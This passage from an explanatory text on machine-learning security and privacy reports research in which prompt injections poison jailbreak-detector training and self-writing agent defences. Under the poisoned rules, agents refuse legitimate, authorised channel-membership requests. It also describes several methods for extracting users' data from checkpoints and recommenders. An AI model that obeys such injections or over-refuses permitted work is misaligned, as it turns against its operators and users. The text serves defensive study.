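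Attackers have also caused antivirus products to block clean files in practice. On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's automated systems issued three incorrect detections that affected hundreds of thousands of customers. The company corrected them within eight hours. Jia and Batchelder, both of Microsoft, traced the errors to hundreds of clean files that had arrived the day before. Somebody had inserted fragments of Microsoft's and other companies' detection patterns into the files, which caused the systems to classify clean files as malicious. In their slides, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (2013), they reported that thousands of crafted files were arriving every month and that the attackers exploited the way antivirus companies share samples.

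Kaspersky Lab (2015), another antivirus company, said it had also issued false detections in 2012, after an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal. In the Microsoft case, unlike the attacks on SpamBayes and Polygraph, the files were clean and the system labelled them wrongly. More accurate labelling would have prevented the Microsoft case, but it would not stop an attacker who sends spam containing a dictionary, because those emails are correctly labelled as spam.

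### Turning one jailbreak into many training examples

Detectors that protect language models also have to learn quickly from new attacks. Rapid Response, a framework Peng and colleagues proposed in 2024, retrains a jailbreak detector after a new kind of jailbreak gets past it. The operator may have only a few examples of the new jailbreak, so a separate language model writes variations of each one. The operator then trains the detector on these variations, labelled unsafe, and on ordinary queries, labelled safe.

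In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker can exploit the step in which a model writes variations of a caught jailbreak. The attacker submits a working jailbreak that also contains a prompt injection aimed at that model. If the injection succeeds, the model writes harmless queries of a kind the attacker has chosen, and the operator trains the detector to treat them as unsafe. Checking the jailbreak when it is collected would not reveal the problem, because it is correctly labelled unsafe and the harmless queries inherit that label only later.

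Writing variations of each jailbreak also multiplies the attacker's share of the data. The detector's training set contained 6,000 examples, half of them variations and half ordinary queries. Each original jailbreak, or reference, had about three variations, so an attacker needed only 18 poisoned references to poison about 1% of the training set.

The multiplier could be much larger in practice. Suppose an operator has caught ten examples of a new jailbreak and expands each into 300 variations to fill the same 3,000 places. If one of the ten is poisoned, its variations make up 300 of the 6,000 training examples, or 5%. The attacker has the most influence when genuine examples are scarce, which is also when an operator has the most reason to use Rapid Response.

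At a poisoning rate of 1%, the detector blocked these shares of harmless queries:

| What the attacker targeted | Blocked in the target group | Blocked in comparable groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 90.5% | Up to 2% in other formats |
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | Up to 23% in other formats |
| JSON, a common data format | 100% | Up to 8% in other formats |
| One academic subject, average of five | 77.8% | 4.7% in other subjects |
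| Queries that mention ChatGPT | 95% or more | Under 20% for rival assistants |

A detector that had gone through Rapid Response without poison blocked almost none of the queries in the format tests. When the attack targeted a subject, the share of questions the poisoned detector blocked ranged from 47% for high school biology to 98% for professional law. Attacks on a format also worked on questions from a different collection, so the detector had learned to react to the format and not just to particular questions. In a separate test, a poisoned detector blocked every coding prompt from a set of real software problems but none of the ordinary queries. Huang and colleagues also found that poisoning could make the detector miss real jailbreaks.

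They tested two defences. The first used a language model to inspect each reference before the variations were written. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean references and missed 10.3% of poisoned ones overall, including 24.1% of those aimed at coding prompts. At the overall rate, about two of 18 poisoned references would get through, and an attacker would have to submit about 175 to get 18 through. The check therefore makes the attack harder, particularly if the operator limits how many references it accepts from one source. The second defence, removing the injected text and keeping the rest, worked badly. It left nothing of 35% of the correctly flagged references and left traces of the injection in 56%. Discarding flagged references would avoid this problem but would lose a few genuine ones.

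The other defence had the variations written by a model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. In the attack on professional law, this reduced the share of harmless questions blocked from 98% to zero. However, the researchers used fixed, handwritten injections and didn't adapt them to the new model. They also cite other work that has broken both this model and various detectors, so the result doesn't guarantee protection against a determined attacker.

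The experiments used a research replica in which the detector was Llama Guard 4, an open model from Meta with 12 billion parameters, and versions of Google's Gemini wrote the variations. Huang and colleagues state that Anthropic uses Rapid Response in the safeguards for its more capable models, citing Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025. Huang is affiliated with both Anthropic and Princeton University, but the experiments did not test Anthropic's detector. The researchers also assumed that the attacker's jailbreaks enter the pipeline, and they give no evidence about how Anthropic selects or inspects the jailbreaks it trains on. The percentages therefore do not measure how vulnerable Anthropic's system is. Before publishing the attack, the researchers informed the organisations they thought it might affect.

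### A defence that writes its own rules

Some newer defences for AI agents learn by writing rules in ordinary language, much as Bugbot does for code reviews. One of them, Self-Evolving Defense (SED), uses a language model to check each completed job for harmful actions by the agent. If the model flags one, a separate step writes a rule against it, and SED retrieves that rule when a similar job comes up.

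In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, a November preprint, Noor and Jiang (2026) attacked SED without access to its rules. They used a simulated workplace chat system in which an agent invites people, manages channels and reads messages. In content the agent would read, they hid an instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and the judge correctly classed this as harmful. A good rule would have barred only membership changes requested in untrusted content. But SED could write a broader rule that treated all membership changes as unsafe, and the agent then refused to make them for authorised users.

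The main experiment used Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, and ran a set of five legitimate tasks about invitations and membership ten times. Without the poisoned episode, the agent completed all 50. After one such episode, it completed 18 of 50 and refused at least one legitimate request in every repetition. It still completed all the unrelated tasks. The original injection failed in all 60 attempts, so an operator who tested only whether SED blocked attacks would have found no problem.

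The effect was smaller in a second set of ten repetitions, in which the agent completed 52% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 36% in the first. More poisoned episodes did not broaden the rule. As the agent handled more legitimate work, its success rate recovered to about 60–65%, but SED never deleted the rule, and the agent still had trouble adding several people at once.

The attack works only if the agent follows the hidden instruction. Three newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, resisted the injections that Noor and Jiang tried, so SED detected no harmful behaviour and generated no rule. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 each resisted all 16 attempts, eight in the chat system and eight in a simulated bank. For DeepSeek, the paper reports only the bank results, where all 16 attempts failed. These tests were small, and other injections might still work. gpt-oss-120b did follow the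 hidden instructions, and poisoning affected it too, though less consistently than Nemotron.

Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct attacks on SED, and all of them failed:

- They tried to get the attacker's instructions copied into a stored rule, but SED wrote a defensive rule instead of repeating them.
- They added many other memories to crowd out a useful rule. SED searches by relevance, so it still found the rule.
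- They supplied related rules in the hope that SED would merge them into an unsafe one, but it kept or strengthened the protection.
- They put false reports of harmful actions into the data the agent read. The judge looked at what the agent had actually done and rejected all ten.
- They divided a harmful action into steps that each looked innocent, and the judge recognised the combined harm in all three tests.

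These failures suggest that SED's judge and memory are fairly robust, at least against attacks of this kind, and that SED's weak point is how broadly it generalises from a real attack. Noor and Jiang cite similar figures for Membrane, another defence that learns from attacks. Poisoning 20% of Membrane's memory raised the attack success rate only from 2.1% to 2.5%, but it raised wrongful refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%.

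SED can also learn bad rules without an attacker. Its judge sometimes flagged legitimate actions as harmful, including adding a colleague to a channel and summarising a restricted channel for someone allowed to read it. Each mistake can produce a rule that blocks similar requests. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens, so to find out, an operator would have to check the judge's verdicts on its own legitimate traffic.

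To limit overly broad rules, the researchers tested each new rule before SED stored it. A language model wrote eight legitimate requests for the kind of action the rule covered, such as adding one person, adding several people or inviting someone from outside the company. The check rejected a rule if it would block these requests, or if it restricted an action regardless of who had asked for it. SED could then try up to twice to write a narrower rule that still caught the original attack.

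They compared this broadness check with a simpler method based on Membrane, in which somebody gives SED one similar but legitimate example along with the attack:

| Condition | Legitimate tasks completed, Nemotron | Legitimate tasks completed, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no fix | 52% | 44% |
| One legitimate example added | 82% | 72% |
| Broadness check | 88% | 60% |
| No poisoned episode | 100% | 100% |

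All 60 attempts at the original injection still failed in every condition, so making the rules narrower did not measurably weaken protection. Neither method was clearly better overall, but the broadness check does not need a person to choose an example, and it covered more kinds of request. With Nemotron, the agent added several people at once in eight of ten repetitions with the check, but only three of ten with the single example.

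During these tests, 15 proposed rules were already narrow enough, the check successfully narrowed nine others, and one remained too broad. SED stored that one anyway because the procedure keeps the narrowest version that still catches the attack. An operator could instead have a person review such a rule, though the agent might be less protected during the review.

Some refusals continued even when the rule was correct. The stored text allowed authorised users to change a channel's membership, but the agent still refused requests that closely resembled the attack. Reading a rule, or asking another model to judge it, cannot reveal this problem, so the operator also has to test whether an agent given the new rule still carries out legitimate requests.

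## Extracting users' data from a model that keeps updating

The easiest way to get users' data is still to copy the operator's logs, which record what users typed word for word, often with a date and an account attached.

In January 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz examined DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the chatbot of the same name. Its researchers listed about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses, most of which looked harmless. They then checked network ports other than the two that websites normally use and found a database that accepted commands without a password. One table held more than a million log entries dating from 6 January, including chat history in plain text and API keys, the secrets that programs use to log in to services. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Fortune (2025) covered the disclosure the same week.

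Wiz's report lists what the database contained but doesn't establish how many people's conversations were there, whether anyone else had copied them, or whether DeepSeek trained on them. Wiz also found that a visitor had full control over the database, which normally includes changing entries as well as reading them. If a model trains on data from such a database, an attacker needs only one open port to both extract users' data and poison the model.

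### Lee Luda

An operator can also expose its logs through the product. Lee Luda, or Iruda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. In January 2021, the country's privacy regulator opened an investigation after complaints about the chatbot's abusive language. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarises the regulator's April decision.

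The chatbot's developer, Scatter Lab, already ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, which collected users' private conversations from the messaging service KakaoTalk. Science of Love, a dating app, gave people advice on the conversations they submitted. The regulator found that Scatter Lab had trained Lee Luda on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. The company had also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a reply database. The chatbot chose its replies from these messages, so people could read a stranger's private message without using an extraction technique.

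The Korea Times (2021) reported that the chatbot gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers. The regulator's findings, as summarised, focus more on what Scatter Lab stored and published than on what appeared in particular chats, but they document another leak. From October 2019 to January 2021, the company shared its models on the code-sharing site GitHub together with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages, which revealed 22 first names, 34 locations and the relationships between the people talking.

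Scatter Lab's terms had mentioned "new service development", and the company treated logging in as consent. The regulator decided that users could not have foreseen a chatbot from those words. It found eight violations, imposed 103.3 million won (about $92,900) in penalties and ordered corrective measures (Park, 2021, *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*). The penalties came to about 172 won for each of the 600,000 users. In a later civil case, a Seoul court awarded up to 400,000 won per plaintiff in June 2025 (Hogan Lovells, *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*). The court rejected the company's argument that it had sufficiently disguised people's identities. Hogan Lovells lists the judgment as under appeal.

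Before the regulator ruled, Scatter Lab announced that it would discard both the database and the trained model, Koo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. Deleting the database alone would have stopped the chatbot from choosing replies from it, but the model had also learned from the much larger set of 9.4 billion messages. Cleaning such data before training is also hard because, as Park points out, it is very difficult in practice to find and remove every piece of personal information in free text.

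### Why two checkpoints leak more than one

Even if an operator protects its logs and its model writes new text, users' data can leak through the weights. A single checkpoint mixes the newest records with everything the model learned earlier. Two successive checkpoints share most of that older material, so an attacker can cancel much of it out by comparing them.

For the running-centre detector with a step of 0.001, this comparison takes one line of arithmetic. Each record moves the centre a thousandth of the way towards it, so if the centre was 50 before the update and 50.03 after it, the new record was 50 + 1,000 × 0.03, or 80. An attacker can learn almost nothing about the newest record from either value alone, but can calculate it exactly from both. If the operator rounds the centre to one decimal place, both values are 50.0 and the attacker learns only that the record was fairly close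 to 50.

An individual's record is harder to recover from a larger update. Suppose the detector instead averages its whole history and learns from 100 new records between the attacker's two observations. If he knows how many records there were, he can calculate the average of the new ones but not their separate values. But if he supplied 99 of them himself, he can subtract his own from the total and recover the last one.

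A neural network has no such simple equation. Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Updates-Leak*, trained another network to work backwards from the change in a model's outputs to the data behind it. Their target was a classifier that returned a score for every possible class. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker chooses 100 probe inputs, records the classifier's scores for them, waits for the update and sends the same inputs again. With ten classes, subtracting one set of scores from the other gives 1,000 numbers.
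2. He builds an imitation of the classifier from similar data of his own. He then makes 10,000 updated copies of it, each trained on a different small set of examples that he knows.
3. He probes the copies in the same way, which gives him 10,000 differences together with the data that caused each one.
4. He trains a network to turn a difference into a description of the update, or into the update's examples, and applies it to the difference he measured on the real classifier.

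When the update contained a single example, the attack identified its class correctly 96% of the time for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 97% for records of Instagram check-ins at places in New York and 68% for handwritten digits. Random guessing would have scored about 10%, 29% and 10%, respectively. The attack could also produce an approximate copy of the example. For the photographs and check-ins, the copy's error was about half that of a random example from the correct class.

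Recovering 100 examples at once required a more complex decoder. It generated 20,000 candidates, grouped them into 100 clusters and kept the candidate nearest the middle of each. Its training objective rewarded at least one close match to every example in an update, so it could not score well by generating one typical image repeatedly.

The results were measurable but much weaker. The reconstructions were 20% to 25% better than typical examples chosen from the attacker's own data. For the digits, they were only 5.5% better than an average picture of the correct digit. The reconstructed photographs were blurred, with the right sort of background and a rough shape. Such reconstructions might reveal what kind of data an operator had just added, but they are far from exact copies of a user's file.

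The attacker in these tests had similar data, knew the classifier's design and usually knew the size of the update. Some of these advantages mattered little. Using a different design for the imitation model reduced performance by less than 2%. When the imitation model used check-ins from Los Angeles instead of New York, accuracy at inferring a single example's class fell from 97% to 89%. The size and content of the updates are a bigger limitation. Salem and colleagues never mixed old data with new, and they tested updates of at most 100 examples, while the online retailer's weekly update contains 200,000 conversations.

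Adding random noise to the scores reduced the accuracy of the single-example label attack on photographs by 17% but had little effect on the reconstruction of 100 examples. Using ten probe questions instead of 100 had a larger effect, making the reconstruction of a single example 71% worse.

### Finding new sentences in a language model

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so an attacker with two checkpoints can see which words became more likely. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, turned this into a differential score. For a sequence of tokens t₁ to tₙ, it is

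DS = Σ [ M′(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) − M(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ]

where M is the old checkpoint, M′ is the new one, and each term is the probability of a token given the tokens before it. A sequence of n tokens can score at most n.

Suppose one of the retailer's customers, Mara Quill, wrote about her kettles last week. Treating each word as one token, the two checkpoints might give these invented probabilities:

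| Token | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Quill | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.800 |
| returned | 0.050 | 0.650 | 0.600 |
| kettles | 0.002 | 0.702 | 0.700 |

The sentence about Mara scores 2.101 out of a possible 4. "Where is my order" scores only 0.03, because its four probabilities barely change, from 0.05, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 to 0.05, 0.42, 0.51 and 0.60. The new checkpoint is still about nine times as likely to produce this question as the sentence about Mara, so an attacker who searched that checkpoint alone for its most likely sentences would find the question first. An attacker who ranked the two sentences by score would find the customer's name first.

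The attacker can search for a sentence without knowing it in advance by scoring every possible first token, keeping the best ones, and repeating this with every continuation of each. This search can miss a sentence that begins with common words, because a few new examples barely change the probabilities of those words. Knowing the beginning of the sentence helps because the search can then start at the rarer words that follow.

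Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues planted five-word phrases in three text collections, trained a model with and without them, and ran the search. For most combinations of phrase and frequency, the search ranked the planted phrase first. Phrases of rare words were easiest to recover. In a collection of 20 million tokens from Reddit, a phrase of rare words planted five times scored 2.83 out of 5 on one model, while a phrase mixing rare and common words planted as often scored 0.23. With 500 copies, both scored above 3.9.

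They also added real messages from online discussion groups to the Reddit data. The phrase "Turkey searched an American plane" occurred six times in the added messages and never in the original data. When the search started from only the first word, the comparison ranked the full phrase second. A search of the new checkpoint alone, starting from the same word, did not return the phrase in its top 10,000 results.

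Some of the high-scoring phrases, such as "West Bank peace talks", did not appear in the messages but fitted the subject of the discussions. An attacker therefore can't treat a high score as proof that somebody wrote those exact words. The attacker may still learn what people have been discussing, which can be sensitive if the data comes from one company's email.

Exposure also depends on how the operator updates the model. Retraining from scratch on old and new data together left the phrases exposed, and adding more harmless data hardly changed their scores. Continuing to train the old checkpoint on new data alone often exposed them much more. The relative score divides each token's change in probability by its old probability. For a phrase that occurred 12 times, this score was about 22 after retraining and 215 after continued training. The score after continued training fell to 5.6 when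 the update also contained a large amount of other text. But the same kind of dilution barely lowered the scores of planted phrases, so an operator cannot rely on it.

Withholding a checkpoint worked better. In one test, the researchers trained the model on a planted phrase, then on other public data, and let the attacker see only the final version. The phrase's score was 0.26, compared with 3.27 when the attacker saw the checkpoint made right after training on the phrase. In a live product, the later batch also comes from users, so withholding one checkpoint protects users in the earlier batch more than those in the later one.

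The models in these experiments were small, and the attacker could usually see the probability of every token in both versions of the model. When the attacker could see only the few most likely tokens from the new checkpoint, the recovered phrases were less clearly connected to the new data. Training with differential privacy also suppressed a planted phrase, but it greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

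### Deleted and corrected records

Deleting somebody's data can expose it to an attacker who compares the model before and after the deletion. If an operator retrains a model without one customer's conversations, only the old checkpoint reflects them. An attacker with both checkpoints can look for sentences that have become less likely. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that an operator could cause such a leak by honouring a deletion request under the EU's data protection law.

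An operator that replaces the old checkpoint on its own servers may still be unable to recall every copy. A phone keyboard might keep the previous model until the phone's owner installs an update, and anyone may have downloaded a model that the operator once published. The risk is greatest when a deletion is the only change between two versions, but the tests with extra data showed that combining the deletion with other changes does not reliably hide it.

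Exact deletion aims to produce the same result as retraining without the record, often with less computation, so an attacker can still make the same comparison if the versions before and after the deletion are published. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead, and Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues left open whether these methods resist the attack.

Correcting a record combines a deletion with an addition. If a customer moves house and the retailer replaces her address throughout its training data, the updated model should be less likely to output the old address and more likely to output the new one. Somebody who knows her name could look for both changes by comparing checkpoints from before and after the update. This risk is a reason to withdraw old checkpoints when deleting data from new ones, but not to keep the data, since a record left in the training set can leak from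 every later checkpoint as well.

### Purchases inferred from public recommendations

Recommendation lists can leak users' data in a similar way, even though they show no scores and mention no users. *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) inferred individuals' choices from changes in such lists.

Suppose an attacker knows eight obscure books that a woman owns, perhaps because she reviewed them publicly. Every day, he checks each book's "people with this book also have" list. One week, the same medical book appears or rises on seven of the lists. Anybody could have caused a change in one list, but few other people own most of those eight books, so the attacker concludes that she has added the medical book to her collection. Bestsellers are poor clues because thousands of customers affect their lists.

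The attacker needs no account on the site and adds no data to it. He can choose between many doubtful inferences and a few reliable ones by changing how many lists must move together:

| Service | What the attacker watched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LibraryThing, a book catalogue | Lists of related books | 58 inferences per user at 50% accuracy, or 6 at 90% |
| Hunch, a recommendation site | Published statistics on pairs of answers | A third of the test users' hidden answers, with no errors |
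| A simulation using Netflix ratings | Lists of related films | 4.5% of active users' transactions at 90% accuracy |

The Hunch result comes from only five volunteers. The attacker knew 15 of each volunteer's answers but not the other five, chose the questions, and knew when the volunteers would answer them. The kind of attack tested on LibraryThing, where the attacker only had to wait, is probably a larger risk for most people. Calandrino and colleagues also ran a limited experiment on Amazon, but had no full purchase records to check their inferences against.

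These inferences differ from ordinary guesses about what similar people like. On eight simulated Hunch users, the attack identified 73.75% of hidden answers, compared with 33.75% for a predictor using the same published statistics. The attack works best on unusual choices, which may also be the most embarrassing to have exposed. It can also estimate when someone made a purchase.

### Planting data to reveal somebody else's

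An attacker who can write to the training data as well as read the results can make other people's records easier to extract. Calandrino and colleagues describe a simple version of this attack against recommenders that find the k users most similar to a given user and suggest what those users bought.

Suppose a site bases its recommendations on each user's five nearest neighbours (k = 5), and an attacker knows eight items in a customer's history. He creates five fake accounts and gives each the same eight items. The five nearest neighbours of any fake account will then most likely be the other four fakes and the real customer. The fakes contain only those eight items, so any other item the site recommends must come from the customer. Calandrino and colleagues estimate that about eight items are enough to single out an average user among hundreds of thousands. If the site lets people edit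 their histories, the attacker can reuse the same accounts against somebody else.

Planted data can have a comparable effect on a neural network. *Truth Serum*, a 2022 paper by Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, showed this for membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker already has a copy of the record, such as a photograph, and adds several copies of it to the training data with a wrong label. The model learns the wrong label if the real record is absent, but the real record's correct label counteracts this if it is present. The planted copies therefore make the model's scores differ more between the two cases, so the attacker can tell them apart more easily. On CIFAR-10, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the share of training examples the attacker could identify rose from 7% to 59%. Poisoning less than 0.1% of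 the data was enough for gains of this kind.

That attack confirms whether a known record was used. *Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda et al., 2024) describes an attack that extracts text the attacker does not already have. The attacker first plants tens of harmless-looking sentences that resemble the text he expects to surround a secret, such as a short description of a person followed by an invented card number. The model learns to memorise numbers in that position. When later training data includes a real person's details in a similar form, the attacker prompts the finished model with the kind of text that would come before them. The attack recovered the secret in more than 10% of attempts, and in up to half under favourable conditions.

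This order of events suits a live training stream because the attacker can plant his sentences in one update and wait for customers to supply the secrets in later ones. A check for private data would find nothing in the planted sentences. But the attacker has to get whole sentences into the text the model learns to reproduce. At the retailer, someone who can only click a thumbs-down cannot do this.

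### What each attack needs

Hosted chat services don't give customers much of the information and access that the checkpoint attacks used. A customer normally sees the text of an answer, not the probability of every token, and can query only the version the provider is currently serving. Updates may also contain far more than 100 examples.

| Attack | Scores | Earlier version | Size of update | Other access |
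|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the logs | No | No | Any | A way into the database |
| Reconstructing a classifier's update | Every class | Recorded scores are enough | Tested up to 100 examples | Similar data for an imitation model |
| Searching for new or deleted sentences | Token probabilities | Yes, to search freely | Works best when the new text is distinctive | None, but part of the sentence helps |
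| Watching recommendations | No, ranked lists can be enough | Recorded lists are enough | Easiest with little other activity | Some of the target's history |
| Creating fake neighbours | No | No | Any | Several accounts and some of the target's history |
| Planting text to collect secrets | No | No | The secret must enter later training | A way to add text to the training data |

Withdrawing an old checkpoint does not erase what an attacker recorded from it. If he saved its answers to 100 fixed questions, he can ask the same questions after the update, as in the attack on classifiers. But when he finds a promising phrase, he can no longer ask the old version how the phrase might continue. A provider weakens this protection when it keeps old versions available for customers' software or serves two versions at once in an A/B test. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

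Hiding the probabilities is only a partial defence, since an attacker can estimate large ones by repeating a question. In the invented example, an attacker who could make the assistant continue the sentence freely after "Mara" would expect to see "Quill" once in 100 attempts before the update and 81 times after it. The probability of the first name only rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, and he would need more than 10,000 attempts on each version to detect that reliably. A limit on queries therefore hinders an attacker searching for any customer's data much more than one looking for a particular customer's.

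Adapting a publicly available model creates another risk, because anyone can download the earlier checkpoint. If the retailer built its assistant on an open model, an attacker could compare the two without having followed the weekly updates. The difference would reflect everything the retailer had added, so one week's conversations would be harder to pick out. The retailer can limit what its assistant returns, but if an employee leaks the adapted weights, the attacker can read every probability in both models and search without a time limit.

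## Choosing what to collect and limiting what the model retains

Deciding what to collect comes before any technical protection. An attacker cannot extract a conversation that the operator never stored, or poison a model through a field that never enters training.

### Deciding what to collect

Much of what the online retailer wants its assistant to learn doesn't require training on customers' conversations. If the assistant quotes an old returns policy, staff can correct the page it looks up. If it handles questions about broken dishwashers badly, they can read a sample of those conversations, find the problem and write new training examples themselves. An attacker could still mislead staff about what needs fixing, but the model wouldn't be trained on any customer's words.

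Live data is harder to replace when the aim is to learn how people write. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* gives colloquial phrases and local references as examples of what its models can learn from conversations with its chatbot, Copilot. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) similarly explains that the company wanted to train on Europeans' conversations with its assistant so that its models would better reflect European languages and cultures.

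If the retailer needs conversations, it can still leave out most of the data attached to them. To train on a rated answer, it needs the question, the answer, the rating and perhaps a few earlier messages, but not the customer's address, payment details or exact location. It can replace each order number with the words "order number" and each exact time with the week. It does need to know which account each example came from, so that it can cap each account's contributions and remove an attacker's data later, but it can store that link separately from the text.

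The retailer must also decide whose conversations to use. It may want to exclude children, and customers often mention people who haven't consented, such as a neighbour who took in a parcel. For everyone else, it needs consent that describes the actual use. Consent to "new service development" was too vague to cover Lee Luda, the chatbot trained on private messages.

Asking for consent also raises the attacker's share of the data, because attackers always agree and some customers don't. Suppose an attacker supplies 2,000 of the retailer's 200,000 weekly conversations, or 1%. If training is on by default and customers behind 30% of the honest conversations turn it off, his share rises to 1.4%. If training is off by default and customers behind only 10% of the honest conversations turn it on, it rises to 9.2%. An operator that switches to voluntary participation should therefore recalculate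 its limits on each account, though the attacker's larger share doesn't justify training on people's data without asking them.

Finally, the retailer has to set a deletion date for every copy of the data, including backups, paraphrases generated from conversations, and files sent to labelling contractors. Old data helps staff investigate slow poisoning, but weekly counts of topics and ratings may be enough for that, and the retailer can keep the counts after deleting the text.

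Deleting stored text doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. If the retailer keeps training the same checkpoint, a conversation it deleted after 90 days may still affect the model years later. The retailer could instead return to the original base model every three months and retrain only on the conversations it still holds. This costs more, but a deleted conversation would stop affecting the model at the next retraining.

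### What the main chatbot providers do

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared 28 policies and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence was weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policy did not mention AI training, so they relied on a notice in its chatbot. Four of the six also appeared to train on children's chats. Because the study relied on what the companies told users, mostly in May 2025, it cannot show which chats they actually trained on.

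Anthropic changed its position while the study was in progress. Previously, it trained on consumer chats only if users had explicitly agreed. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, Anthropic asked users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether to allow training. Existing users had to decide by 8 October to continue using Claude. The deadline was originally 28 September, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The change covered new and resumed chats and coding sessions, but not business or API accounts.

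Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, and King and colleagues read it the same way. Both descriptions are fair. Users did have to make a choice, but under the new policy Anthropic may use the data unless they turn the setting off.

Under the change, Anthropic also keeps chats for five years instead of 30 days if the user allows training. Someone who chats at a steady rate will eventually have about 61 times as many stored conversations that an intruder could copy. If a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic excludes it from future training.

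By late 2026 the main consumer services had these terms:

| Service | Trains on personal accounts by default | How users can refuse | How long the provider keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | A setting, for new conversations | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Claude | Yes, unless the user declines | A setting | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
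| Gemini | Yes | Turning off "Keep Activity" | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with the setting off; up to three years after human review |
| Copilot | Yes | A setting, for future conversations | 18 months |
| Meta AI | Yes | No option in the US; an objection form in the UK and EU | As long as Meta considers necessary, under its 2025 policy |

OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* is the source for ChatGPT's default, and Microsoft is the source for Copilot's retention period. Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* is the source for Meta's options and Copilot's default. It also reports that X trains its chatbot Grok on users' public posts and chats by default, though users can opt out. Businesses usually get stronger terms. For example, OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or API unless the customer agrees.

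Opting out of training does not always keep a user's conversations out of the training data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if a user who has opted out rates an answer, the company may train on the entire conversation. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), feedback from a user who has turned Keep Activity off can include the last 24 hours of chats, uploaded files and data from connected apps. A user who clicks thumbs-down because Gemini misread a medical letter may therefore send Google the letter. An operator could avoid this by storing only the rated answer and asking the user before collecting anything else.

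People may read the data too. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents and real prompts to show that people were reading ChatGPT conversations, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. *Humans may be reading your ChatGPT prompts*, a Tom's Guide summary of the investigation, reports that OpenAI employed hundreds of contractors to read whole conversations and score four possible answers from 1 to 7. OpenAI says it limits access to people who need it and logs every access. Opting out of training stops this kind of review for new chats, but not reviews for abuse or security.

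### Removing names and identifiers

OpenAI told users that it runs conversations through an automatic "Privacy Filter" before these contractors see them, and that it withholds usernames. It has also published an open model of that name, which labels each token in a text as ordinary or as a type of personal information. Software then replaces the personal tokens with placeholders. In OpenAI's own example, "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St" becomes "private_person lives at private_address".

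According to OpenAI's model card, as reported by the website Wyldcode, the filter missed 1.9% of the personal tokens in a corrected version of PII-Masking-300k, a public test collection. Of the tokens it flagged, 96.8% were personal. For the uncorrected version, the software vendor Grepture reports that the filter missed 1.96% of the personal tokens, and that only 94% of the tokens it flagged were personal.

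If the retailer's weekly conversations contained a million personal tokens, a filter that matched the corrected results would miss about 19,000 of them and remove about 32,000 harmless tokens. Some of the missed tokens would be fragments of names that the filter had otherwise masked, and others might make up whole phone numbers. The miss rate could be higher on real support chats, since customers misspell things and use unusual formats. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers, so an operator should measure the miss rate on a sample of its own data.

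Even a perfect filter would not make free text anonymous. Suppose a customer writes: "My husband fell off the lifeboat station roof on Tuesday, so please send the kettle to the primary school, where I'm head teacher." This contains no name, number or address, but people in her town could identify her. King and colleagues cite a case in which contractors shared Meta chats with reporters, who identified at least one person from them. OpenAI's contractors often also saw a summary of what ChatGPT had stored about the user, which could reveal the user's job or general location.

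Pseudonyms have a similar weakness. The retailer could replace each account number with a random code and lock the list matching codes to accounts in a separate system. It could still count each account's conversations and find them for deletion. But if the code stays the same for years, somebody reading the data can combine a town from one conversation with a job from another. Changing the codes every month limits this, but makes it harder for analysts to notice misuse that an account spreads over a long period. Codes calculated from email addresses are weaker than random ones, because anyone who knows the method can run it on a list of addresses and look for matches.

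Destroying the link altogether can prevent users from deleting all their data, which they may not expect. Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers, so these copies remain when the user deletes the originals. OpenAI similarly exempts chats from deletion if it has already separated them from an account. An operator that discovered a poisoning account would also be unable to find that account's examples.

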